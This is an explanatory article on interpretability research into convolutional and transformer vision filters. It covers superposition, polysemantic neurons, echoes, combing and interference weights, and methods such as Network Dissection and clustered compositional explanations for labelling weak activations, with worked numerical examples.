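The method depends on class labels, which *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids. It computes attributions for a unit's strongest activations and groups the activations by which inputs were responsible, using an algorithm that also determines the number of groups. In DINOv2, an image model that is a transformer rather than a convolutional network, one unit's activations formed two groups and another's formed four. DUNE could miss a weak second pattern, since it would not appear among the strongest activations. It could also divide the activations of a pure filter.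 Dog heads facing left and right reach the dog-head detector through different inputs, so they might well form separate groups.

### How a network can store a car in dog filters

Olah and colleagues found a circuit in InceptionV1 that suggests the mixtures in 4e:55 and filter 1660 are not accidents of training. One filter in mixed4c responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom, and it appears to detect only cars. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several filters that mainly detect other things, especially dogs.

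The network formed a clean car detector, then mixed its output with other patterns. We would not expect such a detector to form if cars and dogs were hard for the network to separate. Olah and colleagues propose that this kind of superposition frees filters for more important tasks. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

They do not give the number of filters or the weights involved, but an invented example shows how the storage could work. Suppose a car activates 16 dog filters at 0.25 each, while a dog activates one of them at 1.0. A later filter that detects cars reads all 16 with a weight of 0.25. The car produces

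16 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.0

and the dog produces 1 × 1.0 × 0.25 = 0.25. The car response looks minor in every one of the 16 filters, yet together they give the later filter a signal four times as strong as the dog does. With a bias of −0.5, the later filter responds as follows:

| Image | Activations in the 16 filters | Weighted sum | Later filter's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | All 16 at 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
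| Dog that fires one filter | One at 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Car with that dog | One at 1.25, fifteen at 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Dog that fires four filters | Four at 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The scheme can fail, as the last row shows, because a dog that fires four of the filters is indistinguishable from a car. This is a realistic risk because a single dog may well excite several dog detectors. Using dog filters that seldom fire together could reduce the risk, as could using other filters to inhibit the car detector. Four more dog filters that fire for this dog but not for cars, each with a weight of −0.25, would cancel the false signal.

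In general, if a pattern activates n filters at 1/√n each and a later filter reads them with the same weights, the total is always 1. Spreading the pattern more widely makes each response fainter and makes the reading less sensitive to any one filter:

| Filters sharing the pattern | Activation in each | Added by one unrelated filter at 1.0 | Unrelated filters needed to imitate the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
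| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 8 |

In the 16-filter example, the car response is a secondary function of every dog filter, because a later layer uses it. It would be easy to miss, because cars activate each filter only a quarter as strongly as dogs do, so dogs would fill the list of top images. Removing the car response from one filter would lower the later filter's weighted sum only from 1.0 to 0.94, so a researcher who tested the filters one at a time could conclude that none of the car responses mattered. They would have to remove the car response from all 16 filters together to see the effect.

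### Why rare patterns share filters

Superposition lets a layer represent more patterns than it has filters, but each extra pattern takes up a small part of many filters. Suppose each of a layer's 512 filters responds faintly to four patterns besides its dominant one, which makes 2,048 faint responses. If each extra pattern needs 16 of them, the layer gains 2,048 / 16 = 128 patterns, for a total of 640, or 25 per cent more than one per filter. That is a small gain if the four secondary responses in every filter often cause errors.

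A filter that responds to several patterns causes fewer errors when the patterns are rare. Suppose two patterns each appear in a fraction p of image patches, independently of each other. They appear together in a fraction p² of patches. If p is 10 per cent, one in ten appearances of either pattern coincides with the other. If p is 1 per cent, only one in a hundred does. Some patterns, such as cars and dogs in ImageNet photographs, tend to appear together even less often than they would if they were independent.

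Experiments on small artificial networks support this reasoning. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025) summarizes two of them from 2022. Elhage and colleagues found that as features became sparser, meaning absent from more of the inputs, networks represented more of them than a linear model normally could. This introduced noise that the network had to filter out with a nonlinear step, as the ReLU and bias do in the car example. Scherlis and colleagues treated a network's capacity as a limited resource and found that important features tended to get their own neurons, while less important ones shared neurons.

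This would explain why a filter might have one dominant pattern and several faint ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner representations. In a network that classifies more than a hundred breeds of dog, dog features are common and important, so it makes sense for them to dominate filters that also contain a faint car pattern. But the toy networks only establish that superposition can occur, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) claims only that they show it happens in at least some situations.

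### Polysemantic filters without superposition

A single polysemantic filter cannot prove superposition, though researchers sometimes treat it as proof. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of a model that processes images and text, describes a neuron that fires strongly for circles, squares, pink and red, and weakly for triangles and blue objects, and presents this as strong evidence of superposition. The neuron's activations show that it responds to several patterns, but they cannot establish that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, which superposition also requires.

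Barez and colleagues make the same distinction and note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains one way this can happen, which is that the layer's features are rotated relative to its filters. Let c be the strength of a car and d the strength of a dog, and suppose two filters have the pre-activations

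f₁ = 0.8c + 0.6d

f₂ = −0.6c + 0.8d

Filter f₁ responds to both cars and dogs, but the layer still uses two filters to represent two features. The car feature c equals 0.8f₁ − 0.6f₂ exactly, whatever the value of the dog feature d, so the second response in f₁ causes no interference.

The ReLU somewhat discourages this arrangement. For a car without a dog, f₂ is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the same formula recovers only 0.64 of c. *Feature Visualization* also offers some evidence that filters align with features better than they would after a random rotation. It reports that random combinations of filters often seemed interpretable, but less often than single filters did.

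The car circuit is better evidence for superposition than 4e:55 alone, because it shows a pure feature being spread over filters that respond mainly to other patterns. But Olah and colleagues did not count the features in that layer, so a partial rotation could explain some of the mixing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

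## The case that weak responses are by-products, and whether the network uses them

A secondary response can appear in every test without helping the network. Training changes weights to reduce errors, and a weight that helps a filter detect one pattern may also make it respond to another. If the extra response causes few errors, training may never remove it. The curve filters in InceptionV1 have two weak responses, known as echoes and combing, that may have arisen this way.

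### Echoes

InceptionV1 has curve filters in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. Those in conv2d2 respond to curves in one range of orientations and have an echo, a weaker response to curves turned about 180 degrees from that range. Curve filters in mixed3a also have echoes, but those in mixed3b do not.

Geometry may explain part of this. A curve that bulges upwards and one that bulges downwards look alike in a small window because they share a horizontal tangent. An arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from its tangent by at most 0.8 pixels across the 19-pixel receptive field of conv2d2, but by up to 7.8 pixels across the 59-pixel field of mixed3a. Some conv2d2 filters respond most strongly to tighter curves, which are easier to tell apart. The receptive field of mixed3a is large enough to distinguish the two orientations, so the echoes in its filters may come from conv2d2.

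The mixed3b filters appear to remove the echo by inhibition. Olah and colleagues found that early curve detectors excite a later one with a similar orientation and inhibit one with the opposite orientation. To see how this works, suppose two mixed3a filters, u and d, respond at 1.0 to upward and downward curves respectively, each with an echo of 0.2. A mixed3b filter computes u − 0.5d:

- An upward curve gives 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.
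- A downward curve gives 0.2 − 0.5 × 1.0 = −0.3, which the ReLU sets to zero.

For the curve filters in mixed3b, the echo is an error to cancel, so it is a good candidate for a repeatable response with no function. But another mixed3b filter, one that detects horizontal contours whichever way they bend, could add u and d, and the echoes would slightly strengthen the result.

### Combing

Curve detectors in mixed3b fire more strongly when short lines stick out from either side of the curve at right angles. This effect is called combing, and it appears in optimized images as a fringe along the curve. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none is clearly preferred.

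Three of the possible explanations give combing a use. Many real curves have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face, so the lines could be extra evidence for a curve. Combing might also let curve detectors help detect fur. Or it might help a filter find curves that stand out from their surroundings, since perpendicular lines contrast with the curve's direction more than a plain background does.

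The remaining explanation is that combing is a side effect of how the network builds line and curve detectors. These detectors have to distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture, so parallel lines beside the main one should reduce their response. But if the filter had a negative weight on those lines, a strong texture could cancel the response to a real curve.

The network could limit the reduction by using an edge filter oriented at right angles to the curve. Edge filters in conv2d1 are inhibited by lines perpendicular to their own orientation, which in this case are lines parallel to the curve. Let p be the strength of parallel lines beside the curve and q the strength of perpendicular ones. Suppose the edge filter's activation is

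e = max(0, 0.4 + q − p)

and the curve detector applies a weight of 0.5 to it.

| Beside the curve | p | q | Edge filter | Added to the curve detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Parallel lines | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong parallel texture | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular lines | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Parallel lines can remove at most 0.2, however strong they are. Perpendicular lines add 0.5 compared with an empty background. This increase is combing, but the arrangement needs only the reduction. The edge filter must also have some activation to reduce, so the example includes a constant of 0.4.

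Combing occurs in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on the scene photographs of Places365 instead of ImageNet. It also occurs in line detectors and most other shape filters built from lines. Wheels and clocks alone are therefore a less satisfying explanation, and combing is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But combing could recur whether it is useful or just a convenient shortcut, because similar networks may build line detectors from similar parts.

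Changing the weights to remove combing could help decide between the explanations. If the network then made more errors on wheels and clocks, or on furry animals, that would suggest it uses combing, but if errors didn't increase anywhere, combing would look like a by-product. The researchers who described combing thought such an edit might be possible, but they suggested it as a way to clean up drawings of traced curves.

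### Interference between unrelated patterns

Echoes and combing involve shapes related to the dominant pattern, but superposition can also cause weak responses to unrelated patterns. In the earlier example of a car stored across 16 dog filters, a dog that activated four of them gave the later car detector the same signal as a car, a false signal called interference.

Cars can interfere with dog detection in the same way. Each dog filter fires at 0.25 for a car, so a later dog detector that applies a weight of 1 receives 0.25 when no dog is present. A bias of −0.5 would remove that signal, but a bias of −0.1 would leave an output of 0.15.

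The car detector therefore uses the same 0.25 that the dog detector has to discard. A weak response is a by-product of the whole network only if no later filter benefits from it. Showing this is much harder than showing that one filter ignores it.

### Interference weights

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) apply the same idea to the connections between features. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, the network cannot set every connection independently. Some of the resulting connections are interference weights, which do not help the network and may make it worse.

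They study a model that compresses a list of feature strengths, x, into a shorter list and then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each entry of WᵀW is the effective weight from one feature to one output. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own output, but this becomes impossible if the list is compressed enough.

Take five features stored in two dimensions as the corners of a regular pentagon, an arrangement that toy models of this kind can learn. If each feature's direction has length 1, its weight to its own output is 1. Its weight to each neighbour's output is cos 72° = 0.31, and its weight to each of the other two is cos 144° = −0.81. A bias of −0.31 cancels the leak to the neighbours when one feature appears alone, but some pairs cause errors:

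| Features present at strength 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Outputs 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 appear together, the model's output omits both and includes feature 2, which is absent. If the two rarely appear together, the arrangement may still be worthwhile, because it stores five features in two dimensions.

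Olah, Turner and Conerly trained larger versions with 100 features in 20 dimensions and compared two models that started from different random weights. The useful weights were positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests a test for secondary responses, since one that recurs across separately trained networks is unlikely to be random interference. Combing would pass that test, but it could still be a by-product, because a shortcut can also recur across networks.

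The size of a weight is a less reliable test. In a more complex model, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so researchers cannot remove interference just by ignoring small weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly describe these results as very preliminary.

InceptionV1's bottlenecks also prevent training from setting every connection independently. Once the bottleneck's weights are fixed, only 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 numbers determine all 6,400 weights from mixed3a to a 5×5 filter in mixed3b. Some of the small weights into a filter may therefore be side effects of larger, useful ones.

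### Second responses that arise by chance

A filter may also acquire a second response because of its random initial weights. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and call the result incidental polysemanticity. The initial weights happen to favour the same neuron for two features, and training strengthens the overlap.

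Such overlaps are common if the starting weights are random. Suppose each of 512 features initially has its largest weight on one of 512 filters, chosen at random. The probability that a feature has its filter to itself is

(511/512)⁵¹¹ ≈ 0.37

so about 63 per cent of the features start out sharing. With ten times as many filters, about 10 per cent still would. Training can separate some of them. But *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports that a constant fraction of these collisions can still produce polysemantic neurons.

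Lecomte and colleagues identify regularization, a training penalty that favours certain kinds of solution, as one cause of incidental polysemanticity. A feature spread over n filters at 1/√n each sends a later filter the same signal for any n, as in the car example, but the total activation is √n, so 16 filters give a total of 4, compared with 1 for a single filter. A penalty on total activation therefore favours concentrating the feature on whichever filter had an early lead, and another feature may settle on the same filter. They found that random noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity.

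One objection is that the basic experiment used features that never appeared together. Real patterns sometimes appear together, which would give training more reason to separate them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the theoretical results as applying to simplified settings, although Lecomte and colleagues also observed the effect in trained models.

Even if chance put two patterns on one filter, later layers may have learned to use both, and the second response would then have a function. A mixture that helps the network can also cause interference, as when a network benefits from storing a car in dog filters but the stored signal interferes with a dog detector.

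### How much of the output weak activations supply

A filter's weak activations might matter simply because there are so many of them. One way to measure this is contribution to expected value, which multiplies each activation x by its probability density p(x):

c(x) = x · p(x)

Summing c(x) over all activations gives the filter's average activation, and summing it over one activation band gives that band's contribution to the average.

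For the exponentially distributed positive activations of 3b:379, with average m, those above a supply this share of the total:

share of total above a = (1 + a/m) · e^(−a/m)

| Activation | Share of firings | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Below m | 63% | 26% |
| From m to 5m | 36% | 70% |
| Above 5m | 0.7% | 4% |

Most of the filter's output therefore comes from activations of moderate strength. The strongest ones supply only 4 per cent.

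Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of 3b:379's output, which supports the name "curve detector" better than a simple count of firings does. The other 45 per cent need not come from a secondary response, since it includes faint curves that the labeller missed.

A common secondary response can supply most of a filter's output even if it is weak. Suppose the toy filter's pattern A appears at 1 per cent of positions and pattern B at 20 per cent, always at strength 4 and never together. With the original bias, the results are:

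| Pattern | Share of positions | Activation | Share of firings | Contribution to average | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3.5 | 5% | 0.035 | 20% |
| B | 20% | 0.7 | 95% | 0.140 | 80% |

B causes 95 per cent of the firings and 80 per cent of the total activation, but neither figure proves that B has a function. The network may discard the response in the next layer. Suppose a later filter reads the toy filter with a weight of 1. B's share of the later filter's output depends on the bias:

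| Later filter's bias | Output for A | Output for B | B's share of the later filter's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 57% |
| −0.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 41% |
| −1.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |

A's share of activation alone does not prove its function either. Its activations are strong enough to pass a higher threshold, but a later layer could give the filter a weight of zero.

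Max pooling is another reason to give strong activations more weight. It keeps only the largest activation in each window, so a single A at 3.5 masks any number of Bs at 0.7. If the positions of A and B are independent, about 9 per cent of 3×3 windows contain at least one A, and about 79 per cent contain B but no A. Pooling reduces B's share of total activation from 80 per cent to 65 per cent with a 3×3 window, and to 24 per cent with a 7×7 window.

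Pooling favours the dominant pattern, A, without necessarily removing the weaker one, B. It hides more of B if B usually appears beside A, and less if B usually appears in other images.

### Removing a filter and measuring the effect

Removing a response and measuring how the network changes is a more direct test of use. Oikarinen and Weng did this for the filters of ResNet-50, setting one filter at a time to zero on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they combined the changes in accuracy and loss, where loss measures how little probability the network gave the correct answer:

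impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

They expressed each change as a fraction of the network's total accuracy or loss, so that the two could be combined. A positive impact means the filter helped. They then ranked the photographs by the filter's average activation and added up the absolute impacts from the highest-ranked photograph down.

| Photographs included | First convolution | Last group of layers | All filters |
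|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 0.2 per cent of photographs, or 100 images, account for only 1.5 per cent of the absolute impact, though each has about 7.6 times the impact of an average photograph. The lower half of the ranking accounts for 22.5 per cent overall and almost 45 per cent in the first convolution.

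These results show that researchers miss most of a filter's influence if they look only at its highest-ranking images, but they don't establish that weak activations are useful, partly because the ranking uses the average over the whole image. In a 7×7 grid of activations from the toy filter, a single clear A gives an average of 3.5 / 49 = 0.07, while B at every position gives 0.7. The image with the strong activation would therefore rank below the one that contains only weak activations.

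Absolute impacts also make harmful effects count as much as helpful ones. If a filter has an impact of 0.02 on five photographs and −0.02 on five others, its total absolute impact is 0.20, but its net impact is zero. Interference could produce such a mix. A signed total for each activation band would give better evidence of function, particularly if the researchers ranked individual positions instead of whole images.

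### Removing only the weak activations

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, came closer to testing weak activations separately. They divided each filter's positive activations into five clusters by size, then masked one cluster at a time and counted how often the network changed its prediction.

| Masked activations | Predictions changed |
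|---|---|
| Lowest cluster | 9.7% |
| Second cluster | 12.9% |
| Third cluster | 12.3% |
| Fourth cluster | 11.6% |
| Highest cluster | 13.8% |

Masking the lowest cluster of activations changed predictions about 70 per cent as often as masking the highest. La Rosa and colleagues reason that masking activations the network does not use should never change a prediction, and conclude that the whole range of activations affects the network's decisions. This is good evidence that later layers do not simply discard all weak activations.

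But a changed prediction can be better or worse than the original. If masking removes a false car signal from a photograph of a dog, the network may change its answer from car to dog, in which case the weak activation had been causing an error. To distinguish function from interference, the researchers would also need to report how often masking turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and the reverse.

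Masking a low band of activations can also remove part of a strong detection. Neighbouring filter windows overlap, so a clear curve may produce one high activation surrounded by several lower ones. Zeroing the lower ones changes how the network represents the curve, even if no second pattern is present. A test of B would have to remove weak activations only where B causes them.

### Effects that help and effects that harm

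Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) distinguish the size of a connection's effect from its benefit in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They studied a small transformer that predicts the next token, a piece of text such as a word or part of one. They call a connection effective if removing it changes the model's output, and helpful if removing it increases the average loss.

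Both measures are needed because the largest weight alone can give a poor idea of what the model does. After the token "IN", the largest direct connection to any output favours "utions". That continuation never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make the prediction worse. Other connections usually outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN".

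Across the model, the most effective connections were almost all helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Many connections had almost no effect. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01, which is equivalent to lowering the typical probability assigned to the correct token by 1 per cent.

These are connections in a language model, so the percentages do not apply to InceptionV1, but the same distinction applies to a secondary response. If removing the response changes nothing, the network probably does not use it on those images. If removing it improves the predictions, the response is interfering. If removing it makes the predictions worse on average, the response has a function.

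Detecting a small average benefit takes a lot of data, because the same response can help in one context and hurt in another. Suppose removing a weak response raises the average loss by one hundredth of the standard deviation between images. At the 95 per cent confidence level, a test would need roughly

(1.96 / 0.01)² ≈ 38,000 images

to distinguish that average from zero. All of them would have to contain the response, so the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet test would be too few if it occurred in only a tenth of them.

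For 3b:379, a researcher could start with photographs that activate the filter but contain no curve, even a faint one. Setting the filter to zero only at the positions where it activates in these photographs would test whether the weak activations help the network. If other filters carry the same information, as in the car example, the researcher would have to remove it from all of them at once.

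## What filters respond to at low and middle activation

The detailed evidence so far comes from a few well-studied filters. To find out how common secondary responses are, researchers have to identify what hundreds of filters respond to at several levels of activation. Sorting images by hand, as Cammarata did for 3b:379, is too slow for that, so they usually compare each filter's activations with photographs in which people have already marked the objects. The first versions of this method used only the strongest activations, and a later one covers the whole range.

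### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several image collections into one called Broden. Its labels mark scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, in most cases pixel by pixel. For each filter, the method:

1. runs every image through the network and records the filter's grid of activations;
2. finds the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of those activations exceed;
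3. enlarges each grid to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring positions;
4. marks the pixels where the enlarged grid reaches the threshold;
5. compares the marked pixels with the pixels of each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), added up over the images:

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

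If a filter marks 500 pixels, a concept covers 1,000, and 300 pixels are in both, the IoU is 300 / 1,200 = 0.25. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues note that one filter may detect several concepts by this measure, but they keep only the highest-scoring one. The method therefore leaves out a second pattern that is too weak to reach the threshold, as well as a strong one that scores slightly lower than the first.

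*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low. Two regions of equal size need to share less than 8 per cent of their area to reach it. But some concepts can't score high, because the filter marks only 0.5 per cent of all pixels. A concept that covers 10 per cent of all pixels can't score above 0.005 / 0.10 = 0.05, even if every marked pixel lies on it. The method is therefore biased against large, common things such as sky and walls, which filters may plausibly respond to at weaker activations.

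Network Dissection helped with the earlier question of whether filters are just rotated mixtures of features. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet. The number of concepts with a matching filter fell by 80 per cent, so single filters match nameable patterns much better than random combinations do.

### Formulas instead of single concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced the single concept with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognizes scenes, using 1,105 concepts. Checking every possible formula would take too long, so they used beam search, which repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas with one more concept and keeps the ten best results.

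The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled filter 106 a bullring detector, but the longer formula added baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, and excluded football fields. As with the spoon that activated 4a:143, inputs that seemed to be exceptions fit the dominant pattern once it was described better.

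Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen filters by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69 per cent) detected a meaningful combination of concepts, and that the other 31 per cent fired for at least some unrelated concepts. These figures describe only the top 0.5 per cent of activations.

### Dividing the whole range into clusters

La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to every activation above zero. Their *Clustered Compositional Explanations* applies K-means to form the five clusters used in the masking test. K-means assigns each value to the nearest of five centres, moves each centre to the average of its values, and repeats. For each cluster, or activation band, the method marks the pixels whose activation falls inside the band and searches for the formula of up to three concepts that best matches those pixels.

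K-means doesn't make the bands equally wide or equally full. For a filter with exponentially distributed activations, like 3b:379, the best division into five clusters would be:

| Cluster | Activation, as a multiple of the average | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0 to 0.6 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 29% |
| 3 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 16% |
| 4 | 2.4 to 4.0 | 7% |
| 5 (highest) | above 4.0 | 2% |

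The earlier algorithm took about an hour per filter to search one band, so searching five would have been slow. La Rosa and colleagues sped it up by calculating an upper limit for each formula's IoU from the sizes and outer edges of the labelled regions. If that limit is below the best score so far, the search can skip the formula without missing anything better. This cut the average number of formulas that needed a full comparison from 39,656 to 129, and the time to less than two minutes.

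Most of their results come from the scene-recognition network and layer that Mu and Andreas used. They found similar scores in AlexNet and DenseNet161, in two networks trained on ImageNet, and with a different set of labelled images. They chose five clusters because using more mostly repeated the same labels.

### Default labels at the lowest activations

In the lowest cluster, most filters received nearly the same labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey". To check whether these were real responses to colour, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are random, and found labels of this kind in every cluster. The search returns these labels, which they call default labels, when activations have no particular relation to the concepts, so a cluster with a default label is unspecialized.

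| Cluster | Unspecialized in ResNet18, after the ReLU | Unspecialized in DenseNet161, without a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

The DenseNet layer can produce negative values, so its activations near zero fall in the middle cluster. In both networks, activations close to zero have no specific label. But strongly negative activations in DenseNet usually have one, much as the most negative pre-activations of 3b:379 came from curves in the wrong orientation.

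In ResNet18, the lowest cluster also has the highest average IoU, at 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest cluster. Large regions overlap by chance, so the higher score doesn't mean its labels are better. If a filter's lowest cluster covered a random 34 per cent of the pixels and the label covered 54 per cent, they would share 18 per cent and together cover 70 per cent, for an IoU of 0.26.

The labels for strong activations are far more selective. When La Rosa and colleagues reran the earlier method on the top 0.5 per cent of activations, the filters were active on 18 per cent of the area that matched their formulas, about 36 times the rate expected by chance. But 85 per cent of those strong activations lay outside the matching area, so the formulas do not explain most of the filters' behaviour.

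Default labels are weak evidence against a secondary function. "Unspecialized" means only that no available concept describes the cluster as a whole. A second pattern that caused one in twenty of the lowest activations would hardly affect which formula fitted the whole cluster best. The masking test also showed that the lowest cluster affects the network's output.

### From surroundings to specific objects

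At activations above those given default labels, La Rosa and colleagues observed what they call progressive specialization. Lower activations matched general concepts, such as buildings and sky, and higher ones matched more specific objects. Filter 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rose. Low activations also covered the area around an object, while high activations covered the object itself.

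Filter 455 fits the graded reading well. If a filter detects a particular kind of street, an ordinary street is an imperfect example and should activate it less. Buildings and sky are harder to interpret this way, because they aren't imperfect examples of, say, a street lamp. They could activate the filter because scenes with buildings tend to contain street lamps, which would make them evidence that a lamp is present.

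The spatial pattern could also come partly from enlarging the grid. For a 224-pixel image, the last layer of ResNet18 produces only 7×7 activations per filter. Suppose a filter fires at a single position, at strength 1. Bilinear interpolation turns this into a peak that slopes down to zero at the neighbouring positions:

activation = (1 − |x|) · (1 − |y|)

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the peak, measured in grid steps. The area of the peak divides as follows:

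| Activation after enlargement | Share of the area |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 24% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 7% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 2% |

The filter produced one activation, but the enlarged grid contains every level from 0 to 1, with the lowest around the outside. The search would then label those low levels with whatever surrounds the object. This effect can't explain a specific label for weak activations in images where the filter never fires strongly, so analyzing those images separately would show how much of progressive specialization remains.

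Some filters fit the graded reading poorly. La Rosa and colleagues give filter 368, which matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different clusters, as an example of a filter that responds to unrelated concepts. Such a filter may have a secondary response that a label based on its strongest activations would miss. But all three concepts might involve crossed bars or slats, in which case the filter could have one dominant pattern that has no label in the vocabulary.

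### How many filters respond to several patterns

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 random filters by hand. About 15 per cent responded to related concepts across the whole activation range, and about 85 per cent were polysemantic. They warn that these judgements are subjective. The sample of 128 also leaves a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on the 15 per cent.

La Rosa's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), repeats the figure of 15 per cent and contrasts it with 85 per cent in Mu and Andreas's study of the highest activations. However, Mu and Andreas reported 69 per cent, as the 2023 paper's account of their work implies, so the contrast should be between 69 and 15 per cent. La Rosa may have confused their result with the 85 per cent of filters that the 2023 paper called polysemantic.

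The definitions differ too:

| Source | Activations | Requirement for a filter to count as having one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | Top 0.5% | The filter detects a meaningful combination of concepts |
| La Rosa and colleagues | All above zero | The labels of all clusters are related |
| La Rosa's thesis | All above zero | The concepts within each cluster's label are related, ignoring default labels |

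A filter that matched kitchens in one cluster and streets in another would fail the 2023 requirement but could pass the one in the thesis. Both sources report 15 per cent, so they probably describe the same inspection, but it is unclear which rule the inspectors applied.

A filter now has up to five labels, and one incoherent label is enough to fail it, so the drop from 69 to 15 per cent doesn't mean that weak activations are much more mixed than strong ones. If each non-default label had a 69 per cent chance of being coherent, independently of the others, only about 26 per cent of filters would pass on every label, given the shares of default labels in ResNet18. The requirement that labels also relate to one another would lower the figure further.

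Still, the two counts cover the same layer of the same network. If 31 per cent of its filters are polysemantic at their strongest activations and 85 per cent are over the whole range, roughly half seem to respond to a single pattern at their strongest activations but also match something unrelated at lower ones. This is the best available estimate of how often a label based on strong activations could miss a second pattern, but it is probably too high because of problems with the labels.

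### How the labels can mislead

The first reason is that Broden's vocabulary lacks some of the concepts that filters detect. Mu and Andreas concluded from the images that one filter detects vertical rails. Broden has no label for these, so the filter's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks polysemantic. Of the 128 filters they inspected, 28 had formulas like this, in which the words seemed unrelated but the images shared a visual pattern. Judged by words alone, 53 per cent of the filters would have looked polysemantic instead of 31 per cent. La Rosa and colleagues describe their inspection as an analysis of the concepts in the labels, so they may have counted some such filters as polysemantic.

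The search itself also tends to add unrelated concepts. Joining another concept to a formula with OR raises the score if

k / (n − k) > current IoU

where n is the number of pixels the concept adds to the formula and k is the number of those that the filter also marks. At an IoU of 0.09, the average for the highest cluster, a new concept helps if the filter marks a little over 8 per cent of its pixels. A pure filter can therefore easily acquire a second or third concept that has little to do with what it detects.

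Nobody appears to have repeated the count of 128 filters, but two papers from 2025 address weaknesses in the method. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* aims to find formulas guaranteed to be the best available, which ordinary beam search can miss because it extends only a few candidates at each step. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* removes the need for a fixed set of hand-labeled concepts, which could help with cases like the vertical rails.

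Another problem is that image context far from the pixels the method marks may cause the response. By the receptive-field formula from the first section, an activation in the last layer of ResNet18 can depend on a window 435 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. For example, a filter could fire weakly on a patch of sky because of a tower elsewhere in the photograph, and the method would record a response to sky.

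La Rosa and colleagues tested this by hiding everything in each image except the region that matched the label. They then measured the cosine similarity between the filter's original activations and its new ones. In ResNet18, the similarity averaged 0.64 for the lowest cluster and 0.58 for the highest, so the rest of the image mattered at both ends of the range. Hiding part of an image also creates sharp artificial edges, which may account for some of the change.

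Separate formulas for each cluster also can't express how strongly each pattern should activate the filter. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations can, because they describe a filter as a weighted sum of concepts. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) gives the example "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This formula predicts a medium response to a clear cat, whereas a graded dog detector should respond at that level to an unclear dog. Photographs of both could test which description fits.

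### An earlier count by human observers

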